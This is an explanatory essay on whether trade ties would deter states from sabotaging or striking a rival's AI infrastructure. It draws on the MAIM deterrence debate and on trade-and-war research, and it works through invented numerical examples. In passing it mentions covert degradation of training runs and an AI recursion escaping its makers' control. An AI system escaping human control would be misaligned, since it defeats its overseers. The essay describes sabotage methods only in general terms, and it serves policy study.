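# Does economic interdependence deter attacks on a rival's AI infrastructure?

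## What threats against AI infrastructure are at issue, and how could trade restrain them?

Economic interdependence means ties of trade, investment and supply that two countries could break only at a high cost to both. Scholars have long argued over whether such ties prevent wars. Since 2025 the argument has extended to artificial intelligence (AI) infrastructure, meaning the data centres, power supply, networks and chip factories that developers need to train and run advanced AI. Some strategists expect great powers to threaten a rival's most advanced AI projects with sabotage or even air strikes. The most likely parties are the United States and China, which trade heavily with each other and both rely on a chip supply chain that runs through Taiwan. An attack could therefore hurt the attacker's own economy, and a target that knows this may not take the threat seriously.

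No published study seems to address exactly this question, so an answer has to draw on older research on trade and war and on a much newer literature on threats against AI projects.

### Why a state might attack a rival's AI project

The newer literature largely begins with *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the paper's case and answered its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

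The argument starts with the claim that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might eventually find a way around nuclear deterrence. That lead could also open suddenly through an "intelligence recursion", the term Hendrycks and his co-authors use for AI research carried out entirely by AI systems, with each generation building the next. Critics had pointed out that American and Chinese developers are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a gap of that size into one that nobody can close. They think promises of good behaviour would not help, because Moscow would hardly stake its survival on an American assurance. A recursion might also escape its makers' control, which would give even allies reason for alarm.

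Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that a bid for AI dominance invites sabotage, because a government that sees a rival close to superintelligence would rather wreck the project than wait. If every capable state knows this about the others, each has a reason not to make the bid. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear stand-off, but the mechanism differs. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation, whereas a state that "maims" an AI project acts first, to stop something it fears. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme. The difference also matters for trade, though they do not make this point. By the time a state retaliates for a nuclear attack, there is little commerce left to protect. A state that sabotages an AI project may do so in peacetime,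 while it is still trading with the target, and so could lose the whole trading relationship.

The possible attacks form an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage to learn how far a rival has progressed. Next is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model is late or disappointing. Overt cyberattacks are more severe, such as shutting down a data centre's power or cooling, which the target notices at once. Physical strikes are the top rung. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to explain their ladders to each other in advance, so that the target takes a small act of sabotage as a warning rather than the start of a war.

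They also think that AI projects are vulnerable at every level of escalation. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in data centres too large and too hot to bury easily. Powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. According to *AI Sovereignty* (2026), an attacker could also run information campaigns that feed local anger at data centres and the power and water projects that support them. Physical attacks have already happened. Jabbour (2026) reported for the World Economic Forum that Iranian drones struck facilities of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, in March 2026.

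Other researchers take the scenario seriously but are less confident that it would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "Threat of Sabotage" world much like MAIM and rates its risk of war as high. The paper argues that this world stays stable only while states can see into each other's projects and disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold today, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they may not last.

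The motive for an attack is also open to doubt. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, stress that a decisive and lasting advantage through AI may be technically impossible, but that fear of one could be enough to tempt a rival into preventive war, even at the risk of a nuclear exchange. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, which would make an American project the likelier target for now. Whether anyone would carry out a MAIM threat is also disputed, for example in Wildeford's critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

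### Credibility, interdependence, sensitivity and vulnerability

Patell and Guest call a commitment credible when adversaries believe that the state will uphold it. Similarly, a threat's credibility is how likely its target thinks the threatening state is to carry it out. Game theorists tie this belief to whether carrying out the threat would still be rational when the time came. Suppose a man who works from home threatens to cancel the broadband he shares with a noisy flatmate. He could do it, but the flatmate stays noisy because the man would lose his own connection too. Trade may put a threatening state in the same position.

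The standard account of interdependence comes from *Power and interdependence* (Keohane and Nye, 2012), first published in 1977. It defines interdependence as mutual dependence, which exists only where ties have costly effects on both sides. A country that imports all its oil depends on the seller, while one that spends the same sum on furs and perfume is merely connected to the seller, since it can do without them. A bakery and the café that buys most of its bread are interdependent, because if they fall out, the bakery loses its best customer and the café has nothing to serve at breakfast.

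Interdependence, under this definition, need not be friendly or equal. Keohane and Nye apply the term to the United States and the Soviet Union, each of which could destroy the other. They argue that bargaining power comes from unequal dependence, because the side that would lose less from ending the relationship can threaten to end it.

Keohane and Nye then distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability, which can be hard to tell apart from the size of a trade flow alone. Sensitivity is the loss a country suffers immediately when a tie breaks, before it has changed any policy. Vulnerability is the loss that remains after it has looked for substitutes. In their example, two countries each import 35 per cent of their oil. A price rise hurts both equally at first, but if only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. The United States imported about 85 per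 cent of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but in their view its vulnerability can't be judged from that figure without knowing how much money and time substitutes would take.

A country can be more sensitive than its neighbour but much less vulnerable if it suffers badly at first and then adapts quickly. This makes it harder to infer restraint from trade statistics. A large volume of trade between two rivals suggests that a break would hurt at first, but it does not show how long the pain would last, and a leader planning an attack may care mostly about that.

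### Four ways in which an attack costs the attacker

Hendrycks and Khoja do not work out what an attack would cost the attacker's economy. Keohane and Nye's concepts suggest dividing that cost into four kinds of loss, though Keohane and Nye never applied the concepts to AI. The comparisons below between a covert cyberattack and a missile strike are inferences.

An attacker's most obvious loss is the goods it used to get from the target, and the size of that loss depends on what it hits. A data centre that trains a model for the target's own government supplies nothing to the attacker. A commercial one may have customers in the attacker's country, and a chip factory may supply the attacker's own AI companies, which is why Taiwan is so prominent in this debate. A covert cyberattack that spoils a training run leaves the buildings, the machines and the trade between the two countries intact.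 At worst it interrupts a service for a while, so the attacker's sensitivity matters much more than its vulnerability. A missile that destroys a factory cuts off the supply until someone rebuilds the plant or another producer steps in. Hendrycks and Khoja count fragile hardware supply chains among the reasons sabotage is feasible, but that fragility should also worry an attacker that buys from the same chains.

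An attacker can also damage what its own citizens and companies own or earn. Private companies hold the key American AI assets, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and such companies often have shareholders, suppliers and customers abroad. If an attack destroys a data centre, a firm in the attacker's country that makes cooling equipment for it loses those orders, even if the attacker's country never imported anything from the data centre's owner. A covert cyberattack does not always do less of this damage than a missile strike, because malicious code can spread to other machines that run the same software, including some in the attacker's country. If the code stays on its target, the harm is a delayed model and perhaps a quarter of poor earnings for the victim. A missile strike destroys hardware worth billions of dollars, and investors from the attacker's country bear their share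 of the loss. The attacker's equipment makers might hope to profit from the rebuilding, but it is hard to imagine either government letting them sell after a strike.

Unlike these losses, economic retaliation requires a decision by the target or its allies, who can raise tariffs, freeze assets or stop selling goods that the attacker cannot replace. How much this hurts depends on the attacker's vulnerability, meaning how poor its alternatives are. Keohane and Nye illustrate this with the grain trade of 1972 to 1975. Soviet purchases drove American grain prices up sharply, and the Soviet Union needed the grain, so both economies were sensitive to changes in the trade. But the United States could store its surplus, accept lower prices at home or give more away as food aid, while the Soviet Union would have had to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. The United States had bargaining power because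 it could stop selling with less harm to itself.

Before they retaliate, the target and its allies need to know whom to punish. It is usually clear who launched a missile, but the source of a covert cyberattack may never be known. *AI Security Priorities* includes disputed attribution among the situations that American deterrence policy must be able to handle. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that under MAIM, sabotage deters even when nobody can trace it, because the risk of failure discourages a developer whoever is behind it. Yet they also want states to communicate beforehand what they would sabotage. A state that has done so becomes the obvious suspect when a project of that kind breaks down, and the clearer its threat was, the less it can count on escaping punishment.

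Finally, an attacker can suffer losses through markets and third countries even when nobody means to inflict them. Keohane and Nye note that the costs of interdependence need not be intentional. Investors sell shares and move money away from a possible war, and insurers charge more to cover ships. Companies in neutral countries that relied on the destroyed data centre may look for partners who seem less likely to start a war. These losses depend on what people know about the attack. A covert attack that passes for a technical failure affects little beyond one company's share price, at least until the truth comes out. A missile strike is news within the hour, and investors must then consider the chance of further strikes, which could cost them far more than the loss of the data centre.

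On this reckoning, the economic cost of an attack rises steeply towards the top of the ladder, while the lower rungs cost fairly little even between close trading partners. Whether that cost deters an attacker depends on what it thinks is at stake. Keohane and Nye expect states to use more powerful and more expensive instruments as their interests in a dispute grow. They also observe that force has often become so costly, and threats of it so hard to believe, that only a desperate state would rely on it. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence might be that desperate. If it would risk nuclear war to prevent this, as Patell and Guest consider possible, the loss of an export market would not deter it.

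Few governments would be so sure, however. According to Patell and Guest, a government may not know whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether its rival is close to one, or whether the rival would use it to crush anybody. The danger would be speculative, while many of the trade losses from an attack would be nearly certain, so economic costs could have some influence on the decision to attack.

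The question to test is whether these costs stop attacks, only make them rarer, or shift them to cheaper forms. Each would produce a different pattern of incidents. If the costs stop attacks, rivals with close economic ties should leave each other's AI projects alone at every level of escalation. If they make attacks rarer, incidents should become less frequent at every level without disappearing. If they shift attacks to cheaper forms, rivals should avoid missile strikes but continue espionage and covert sabotage, perhaps more often than before.

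## Does the economic cost of an attack make the threat less credible?

How much lost trade weakens a threat depends on how large the loss is compared with the harm the threatening state fears from its rival's AI and with the risk of war that any attack carries. Nobody can measure these quantities, but a hypothetical example with round numbers helps show how they interact.

### An invented example

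Suppose a state, the threatener, believes that a rival's AI project has a probability q of ending in disaster for the threatener. The disaster would be a loss of 100, in whatever units the threatener's leaders use to compare gains and losses. If the threatener does nothing, its expected loss is 100q. An attack would halve the risk, reducing that loss by 50q, but the war that might follow adds an expected loss of 20. The threatener should attack if 50q is greater than 20, that is, if q is above 0.4.

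Now suppose the two states trade, and an attack would cost the threatener 10 in lost trade. The attack is then worthwhile only if it saves more than 30, so q must be above 0.6. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 50 per cent would attack a country it did not trade with, but not a trading partner.

Trade has less influence on the decision when the feared loss is larger. If the disaster would cost 200, an attack saves 100q, and the thresholds fall to 0.2 without trade and 0.3 with it. Trade then changes the decision only if the government puts the chance of disaster between 20 and 30 per cent, a range half as wide as before. If the disaster would cost 1,000, the range shrinks to between 4 and 6 per cent.

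Trade can also make a threat not credible. If the attack removed only a quarter of the risk of losing 100, it could save the threatener at most 25. Without trade, the threatener would still attack if q were above 0.8. With trade, the attack would cost 30, more than it could save, so the threatener would not attack however high q was.

The economic cost of an attack also affects whether the target should continue its project. Suppose that continuing is worth 20 to the target, and that an attack would do it 40 in damage. It should stop if it thinks an attack is more than 50 per cent likely, because the expected damage then exceeds the value of the project. If the target would also lose 10 in trade, its total loss would be 50, and it should stop if it thinks an attack is more than 40 per cent likely.

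Trade therefore makes an attack less likely, but it also means that a smaller chance of attack is enough to deter the target. Which effect is larger depends on what the target believes. Suppose it knows all the figures except q, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Without trade, the threatener attacks whenever q is above 0.4, so the target puts the chance of an attack at 60 per cent and stops. If each side would lose 10 in trade from an attack, the target's estimate falls to 40 per cent, and it does equally well by continuing or stopping. The result changes again if one side depends on the trade more than the other.

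| Threatener's trade loss | Target's trade loss | Chance of attack | Chance needed to deter | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 50% | stops |
| 10 | 10 | 40% | 40% | indifferent |
| 5 | 15 | 50% | 36% | stops |
| 15 | 5 | 30% | 44% | goes on |

With these numbers, trade ruins the threat if the threatener has more to lose, and slightly strengthens it if the target has more to lose. This applies Keohane and Nye's point that the less dependent side has the bargaining power to threats of sabotage. Total trade is the same in the last three rows, so a target that looked only at the total could not tell whether to take the threat seriously.

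### Each side can exploit the other's caution

Many scholars hold that commerce prevents conflict because violence is costly (e.g. Hegre, Oneal and Russett 2010, *Trade Does Promote Peace*). *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?* (Morrow 1999) examines this argument with game theory and finds it incomplete. Both governments can see how much they trade before a dispute begins, so each can anticipate how the fear of losing that trade will affect the other. This fear makes a state less willing to fight and so discourages it from starting a dispute, but the state also knows that its opponent is less willing to fight and more likely to make concessions, which gives it a reason to start one. Morrow concludes that the net effect of trade on conflict is indeterminate.

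Something similar can happen between two business partners if a lawsuit would ruin them both. Neither wants to sue, so each may be tempted to take a little more than his share of the profits.

If Morrow's argument applies to AI, trade could increase the number of threats even while it reduces the number of attacks. A government may be more willing to demand that a rival halt a training run if it knows the rival would lose a lot in a confrontation. The rival may be more willing to ignore the demand if it knows the government would lose a lot too. Neither would want to fight, but each might think it safe to stand firm.

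Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, go further and argue that the fear of losing trade will usually not affect whether states fight. In their example, two states, A and B, compete for 100 dollars, and each has an even chance of winning a fight. Fighting would cost A 20 dollars and B between 0 and 40 dollars, but only B knows its own cost. A offers B 30 dollars and keeps 70. B accepts if fighting would cost it at least 20 dollars, so half of all possible opponents accept and the other half fight.

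Next, they add trade worth 10 dollars to each side, which a fight would destroy. B now has more reason to accept 30 dollars, but A knows this and offers only 20, so B's reluctance to fight gets A a better deal. B's total is still 30 dollars including the trade, so adding trade doesn't change which opponents accept and which fight.

This result depends on A aiming its offer at the average opponent, but A could do better. If we rework the example with their figures, A's most profitable offer without trade is 40 dollars, which three-quarters of possible opponents would accept. With trade, A's best offer is still 40 dollars, but every opponent now accepts because each also keeps 10 dollars of trade. A does not lower its offer, because doing so would risk its own trade as well. Hard bargaining can therefore reduce the pacifying effect of trade but need not eliminate it. Morrow's more cautious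 conclusion seems safer.

Gartzke and colleagues allow an exception. If fighting would cost B between 50 and 90 dollars, B can never expect to gain from it and prefers any settlement. They think economic losses rarely reach this level except in minor disputes. A government that believed in superintelligence would hardly consider a dispute over it minor, but many acts of sabotage on the escalation ladder might be minor if they only delayed a rival by a few weeks.

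### Giving up trade to show resolve

Economic ties can also make a threat more credible. Governments often bluff, so a rival has little reason to believe one that merely says it is ready to fight. Gartzke and colleagues argue that a state can make itself believed by accepting an economic loss. A government that expects to fight will lose its trade with the rival anyway, so it gives up little by cutting that trade first, whereas a government that would never fight wants to keep it. The rival can then infer that the threat is real and offer better terms before fighting starts. States without economic ties lack this option and may have to use force to show that they are willing to fight.

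Their main historical case is the Agadir crisis of 1911. France sent troops to the Moroccan capital in June, and Germany demanded compensation. When negotiations broke down in July and war seemed close, France and Britain began withdrawing money from German banks. By September this had caused a financial crisis that endangered Germany's ability to convert its currency into gold. All three countries had an interest in preserving that convertibility. In November Germany gave way and recognised Morocco as a French protectorate.

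Gartzke and his co-authors also cite the Suez crisis of 1956. After Britain and France attacked Egypt, the American government sold pounds and threatened to block Britain's access to International Monetary Fund reserves. Britain ordered a ceasefire the day after the sales began. This case looks more like punishment than a costly signal, because the sales probably hurt Britain far more than they hurt the United States. But Gartzke and his colleagues do recommend signals that damage both sides. A state that harms only itself shows that it is determined, but it then has to bargain from a weaker position.

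The same method could work for a threat against an AI project. In the invented example with losses of 10 on each side, suppose the threatener first cuts off trade and then threatens to attack if the target continues. If the target gives in, the threatener has lost 10 to avoid an expected loss of 100q, which is worthwhile only if q is above 0.1. The target can therefore rule out values of q below 0.1. With the trade already lost, the threshold for an attack also drops from 0.6 back to 0.4. Two-thirds of the values between 0.1 and 1 lie above 0.4, so the target puts the chance of an attack at 67 per cent. That is well over the 50 per cent needed to make the target stop once it has no trade left to lose.

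A third of the threateners who cut off trade in this example would be bluffing, because they fear the project enough to sacrifice 10 but not enough to risk a war. The larger the feared loss, the more kinds of government would make the sacrifice, and the less the sacrifice would reveal about any one of them. A threatener can also use a trade cut as a signal only once. If the target continues the project anyway, the threatener has used up its peaceful option and has less reason than before not to attack.

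Applying this theory to superintelligence raises a deeper difficulty. The political scientist James Fearon offered several explanations of why states fight when a bargain would leave both better off. Gartzke and colleagues build on only one of them, that each side hides how determined it is. The fear behind MAIM comes largely from another, that a state may be unable to bind itself to keep a bargain once it has become stronger. China could cut off trade to show how much it objects to an American project, but that would not make the United States any more likely to keep a promise of restraint after the project had succeeded.

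### What critics of MAIM count as a cost

The theories above are about trade and war in general. Researchers who have debated MAIM since 2025 ask more directly whether a state would carry out a threat against an AI project, but they have mostly looked at consequences other than economic losses.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims and gives each a probability. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If that claim is true, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. If both are true, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He treats the three as largely independent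 and multiplies them to get about 25 per cent.

Delaney's reasons why China might hold back mainly concern escalation. China may expect fierce retaliation, especially if it strikes American soil. Using long-range missiles would increase that risk, because the United States apparently could not tell whether they carried nuclear warheads until they landed. China might also believe it can catch up by copying American advances, or might never identify a clear moment to act. Missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are also far outside what states now consider acceptable, whereas cyberattacks are already common.

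The loss of trade with the United States is not among these reasons. Delaney mentions trade once, when he suggests that the United States might choose not to crush China, even after gaining a decisive lead, in order to keep the gains from trade. If Chinese leaders believed this, they would have less to fear from American superintelligence and so less reason to attack. That would lower Delaney's first probability, although he does not draw this conclusion.

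His estimate can also illustrate Morrow's point. Suppose counting lost trade lowers the chance of a Chinese attack from 60 to 50 per cent. If the United States also fears losing trade, the chance that it backs down might rise from 60 to 70 per cent. The overall probability would still be about 25 per cent.

Escalation is just as central to Wildeford and Delaney's critique. They point out that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, so the United States could reasonably doubt a Chinese threat to attack. If a nuclear exchange is a serious possibility, lost exports would probably add little to the case for restraint.

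In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues that American and Chinese nuclear forces may do much to discourage large attacks on either country's AI. His subject is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does a broad range of important tasks better or more efficiently than people and can improve itself. He adds that there must be a threshold below which an attack would have little or no potential to provoke a nuclear response, and that neither side can be sure in advance where it is.

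The loss of trade might have the most influence on limited attacks such as openly shutting down a data centre's power supply. Such an attack is probably too small to start a nuclear war but too visible to leave trade untouched, so the economic loss could be a large part of the harm the attacker expects to suffer. By contrast, fear of nuclear war probably decides whether a state launches a wave of missile strikes, and a hidden cyberattack puts little trade at risk. None of the participants in the debate makes this argument, however, and it depends on the inference that trade would suffer.

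Whether economic losses could deter an attack also depends on how much the attack would achieve. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expresses doubt that sabotage could do more than delay a determined developer. Training staff watch a model's performance closely, so they could notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In a small sample of simulation exercises about an AI race, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, and both sides continued more slowly.

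If these doubts are right, a moderate trade loss may outweigh the benefit of an attack, as in the invented example where the attack removed only a quarter of the risk. Governments can try to reduce that benefit. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI more resilient to deter conflict without slowing AI development. If the owner of a data centre can quickly replace it, a rival has less reason to sacrifice trade to destroy it. But resilience does less to prevent attacks that cost almost nothing because, as Mueller notes, a state has little incentive to refrain from them even if they will very probably fail.

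Lower fears of AI would have the same effect as weaker sabotage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state safely invade a rival with well-protected nuclear forces, nor give it much power to coerce one. A government that accepted this would see less to gain from an attack, so the trade it stood to lose would weigh more in its decision. Mueller adds that decisions depend on what leaders believe AI can do, rightly or wrongly. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI when its rival feels insecure. He wants to prevent attacks in general, but his advice also bears on trade because a frightened government is less likely to care about its exports.

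### Whether the target would give in

Even a credible threat can fail to deter. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state that stops its AI project under threat loses the project, while a state that refuses loses little more if it is attacked. It may as well continue and hope that the attack never happens or doesn't work. MIRI similarly argues that the prospect of delay won't deter a state that hopes for world dominance or fears subjection to a rival, so MAIM would probably have to threaten damage beyond the AI project.

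This objection does not apply to the invented example, in which the target loses 40 if attacked, twice the value of its project. If the target would lose only the project, worth 20, it has no reason to stop unless an attack is certain. If it would also lose 10 in trade, it should stop at any likelihood of attack above 67 per cent. The target can protect its trade by stopping, whereas the MAIM threat otherwise gives it nothing to protect. But under the earlier assumptions about q, the threat still fails if both sides would lose the same amount of trade, whatever that amount is, because the chance of an attack falls too far. It succeeds only if the target has considerably more trade to lose than the threatener. For instance, if the target would lose 15 in trade and the threatener none, the chance of an attack is 60 per cent, just above the 57 per cent needed.

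Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection without mentioning trade. They say threats of sabotage can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. If others threaten it mainly over the riskiest methods, such as fully automated AI research, it may choose safer ones. And if it ignores a series of gradually harsher measures, its rivals will have good evidence of its intentions before they consider anything more serious. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a project, but a weaker one of MAIM as a way to stop it, although they say that in practice they do not expect any state to continue whatever the consequences.

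Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the escalation ladder makes the threat credible, because a state that has already carried out a small act of sabotage has shown that it is willing to do more. They also argue that a threat doesn't need a precise trigger. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Both arguments concern the threatener's willingness to act, but neither covers what acting would do to its own economy.

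MIRI's essay comes closest to accounting for the attacker's own economic losses. It defines the will to carry out a threat as resolve despite the costs that the threatening state imposes on itself. Lost trade would clearly fit that definition, but the essay never lists it. It mentions economic harm only as a punishment for the other side, such as the sanctions that might follow a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) likewise mentions severe economic sanctions as a possible way to enforce agreements on AI. Mueller describes mutually beneficial exchange as a reward for good behaviour and warns that a state can later withdraw it. Mueller, MIRI, Delaney, Wildeford, and Hendrycks and Khoja all omit lost trade from the reasons an attacker might hold back.

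Mueller writes that threats of retaliation tend to lack credibility if carrying them out would hurt the state that makes them. He has mainly military retaliation in mind, but the principle also applies to trade, because a country that cuts off trade after an attack hurts its own exporters and consumers. It might settle for a milder response, and an attacker that expects this will take the threat less seriously. In the invented example, if the threatener thinks there is only an even chance that the target would end the trade worth 10, its expected trade loss is 5, and it attacks once q passes 0.5 instead of 0.6. Losses through the markets don't depend in this way on the target's willingness to retaliate.

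## Do countries that trade with each other fight less?

Morrow's analysis showed that theory alone cannot determine whether trade makes attacks rarer. Scholars have studied past conflicts statistically since 1980, and most find that two countries fight less often when they trade more with each other. But the effect may be tiny for countries far apart, and trade with third countries may make fighting more likely. These studies count wars and open military disputes, so they are an imperfect guide to attacks on AI projects.

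### Why trade might prevent wars or cause them

In 1748 Montesquieu wrote that trade makes two nations depend on each other, because one needs to buy and the other to sell. The British writer Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that even the winner of a war no longer profited, because an industrial country's wealth consisted largely of credit and commerce, which an invasion would ruin. Richard Rosecrance, an American political scientist, added in *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986) that governments could choose to seek wealth through territory or through trade. Japan and West Germany had failed at conquest and then grown rich as exporters.

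The liberal view in international relations is that countries that trade with each other fight less, because war forfeits the gains from trade and conquest brings in too little to replace them. Only the lost trade seems relevant to attacks on AI projects. A state that wrecks a rival's data centre wants to deprive the rival of it, so the low returns from conquest would hardly matter.

Realists start from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them. Kenneth Waltz argued that close ties give states more to quarrel about, and that a state will try to control what it depends on or reduce its dependence. John Mearsheimer argues that states put survival before prosperity because a state must survive to enjoy its wealth. In *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, Snyder (2015) sums up the realist position as the view that interdependence means vulnerability, which a state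 may try to escape by seizing the resources and markets it needs. He thinks considerable evidence supports both schools.

Realists differ on how trade affects war. The Cato Institute's *Economic Interdependence and War* attributes to them the view that commerce rarely drives decisions about war and peace. If so, trade should make no difference to the number of wars. But if dependence frightens states into seizing what they need, trade should make wars more frequent. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence might ignore its trade with the rival, or it might see that trade as one more way for the rival to dominate it.

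### Trade that leaders expect to lose

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, tried to settle the dispute in a 2015 book that is also called *Economic Interdependence and War*. He argues that the current volume of trade matters less than leaders' expectations about future trade. Dependence restrains a state that expects valuable trade to continue, because war would interrupt it. But a dependent state that expects others to cut it off foresees decline and may prefer to fight while it is still strong. A roundtable on the book from H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and security scholars, describes why Copeland needs expectations as an additional variable: liberals and realists both have a plausible case.

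A country that expects to keep trading with a partner has a reason to maintain good relations. If it expects the trade to end, it may let relations deteriorate, and may also take what it can from the partner.

The invented example from the previous section shows both effects. In it, a threatener with trade worth 10 to lose attacked only if it put the chance of disaster above 60 per cent, while one with no trade attacked above 40 per cent. If the trading threatener is sure its trade will end whatever it does, its threshold also falls to 40 per cent. If an attack would also win back supplies worth 5, the threshold falls to 30 per cent. A state that depends on trade and expects to lose it can therefore be more willing to attack than one that never traded.

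Copeland's theory is closer to the reasoning behind MAIM than the liberal theory is. Hu (2021), reviewing the book in a Chinese journal, points out that the theory assumes states mainly want security, rather than welfare or honour, and that it combines economics with preventive war, a war a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. A government considering sabotage to stop a rival's superintelligence has the same motive. If the rival is also cutting off its trade, the government has two reasons to expect decline.

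The theory's weak point is its account of where expectations come from. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that Copeland does not trace them to objective features of the international system, and they cite Snyder for the same criticism. This makes the theory hard to test, because a historian who knows that a war broke out can usually find a minister who was pessimistic about trade beforehand. Leaders may also expect trade to be cut off because they are already planning something that would cause it.

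### What the early statistics found

Solomon Polachek published the first large statistical study in 1980. It covered 841 pairs of countries over ten years and found that mutual dependence made conflict less likely, according to Thoenig's survey of this research, *Trade in the shadow of war* (2024). Most later studies use a list of "militarised interstate disputes" from the Correlates of War project, an academic database. A dispute enters these studies if a state displays force, uses it, or fights a war with at least 1,000 military deaths. Researchers count all three because wars are rare, with fewer than 150 between states since 1815.

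Oneal and Russett's best-known early test, *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), covered the years 1950 to 1985. They studied pairs of countries that were neighbours or included a major power, since other pairs seldom have the means or the occasion to fight. For each pair, they divided the two countries' trade with each other by each country's national income, and used the figure for the less dependent side, which is freer to break the relationship. Pairs with higher figures had fewer disputes. Oneal and Russett later extended the data back to 1885 and reached the same conclusion.

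In a 1996 study of the years 1870 to 1938, Katherine Barbieri found that pairs of countries with very extensive trade ties were more likely to have militarised disputes. Erik Gartzke studied capital instead of trade in goods. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), which covers 1950 to 1992, he found fewer disputes where governments let capital cross their borders freely. This fits his earlier work with Li and Boehmer, which argued that financial ties let a state show its resolve without fighting.

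Some of the disagreement between Barbieri and the liberals comes from how they measured dependence. Barbieri used each partner's share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett used trade as a share of national income. Suppose a poor country's foreign trade is worth 4 per cent of its income, and half of that trade is with one neighbour. Its dependence on the neighbour is 50 per cent by Barbieri's measure and 2 per cent by Oneal and Russett's. A war with the neighbour would cost it only trade worth 2 per cent of its income, so the income-based measure is closer to what the liberal theory is about.

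Neighbours trade more than distant countries do, and they also fight more, often over borders. A study that leaves out distance could therefore find that countries that trade more also fight more, even if trade had no effect on conflict. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) note in *Make Trade Not War?* that Barbieri left distance out of her analysis.

Reverse causation distorts the results in the other direction, because war destroys trade. Glick and Taylor, whom Thoenig cites, studied 1870 to 1997 and found that trade between warring countries falls by 85 per cent and takes about ten years to recover. Ukraine sent 25.7 per cent of its exports to Russia in 2012 but only 9.9 per cent in 2016, after the fighting of 2014. Someone comparing countries in 2016 might conclude that the two were enemies because their trade was modest.

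Comparing different pairs of countries may also make trade appear responsible for the effects of something else. France and Germany, for example, differ from India and Pakistan in many ways besides their trade. Comparing the same pair at different dates is safer. Thoenig says most early studies did not do this and generally failed to account for trade and war influencing each other.

### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

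Martin and colleagues tried to avoid these problems with 223,788 yearly observations of country pairs between 1950 and 2000. They measured imports as a share of national income four years before each observation, so that a new conflict could not already have reduced the trade. They also separated bilateral trade, which the two countries do with each other, from multilateral trade, which they do with all other countries.

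They expected trade with a rival and trade with the rest of the world to have opposite effects on the risk of fighting. A country loses more by fighting a rival it buys a lot from, but it loses less if it also buys from the rest of the world, because it can replace the rival more easily. In Keohane and Nye's terms, trade with others makes a country less vulnerable to a break with any one partner.

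The results mostly supported this. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the estimated chance of a military conflict in 2000 was 4.46 per cent. It would have been 4.81 per cent if bilateral trade had stayed at its 1970 level, or 3.41 per cent if multilateral trade had done so instead. Both kinds of trade grew over those thirty years, and on balance their growth raised the risk by about a fifth.

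The evidence that multilateral trade makes conflict more likely is stronger than the evidence that bilateral trade makes it less likely. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries with itself over time, only the effect of multilateral trade remained. They attribute the loss of the bilateral effect to poor records of trade between countries in conflict, which is plausible but leaves the liberal claim less secure than the headline result suggests. Later research has given that claim some support. Hegre and colleagues, for example, jointly estimated how trade and conflict affect each other and still found that bilateral trade reduced war.

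Martin and colleagues find that both effects become extremely small beyond 2,000 kilometres, and the United States and China are farther apart than that. They attribute this to distant countries rarely having disputes that could escalate, which leaves little for trade to prevent. But the United States and China have disputes over Taiwan and now AI, so this explanation may not apply to them. It is also unclear whether trade with third countries endangers peace at that distance. The Cato Institute's *Does Trade Integration Contribute to Peace?*, a summary of research by Lee and Pyun, reports that general openness to trade contributes more to peace between distant countries, while bilateral trade does more for neighbours.

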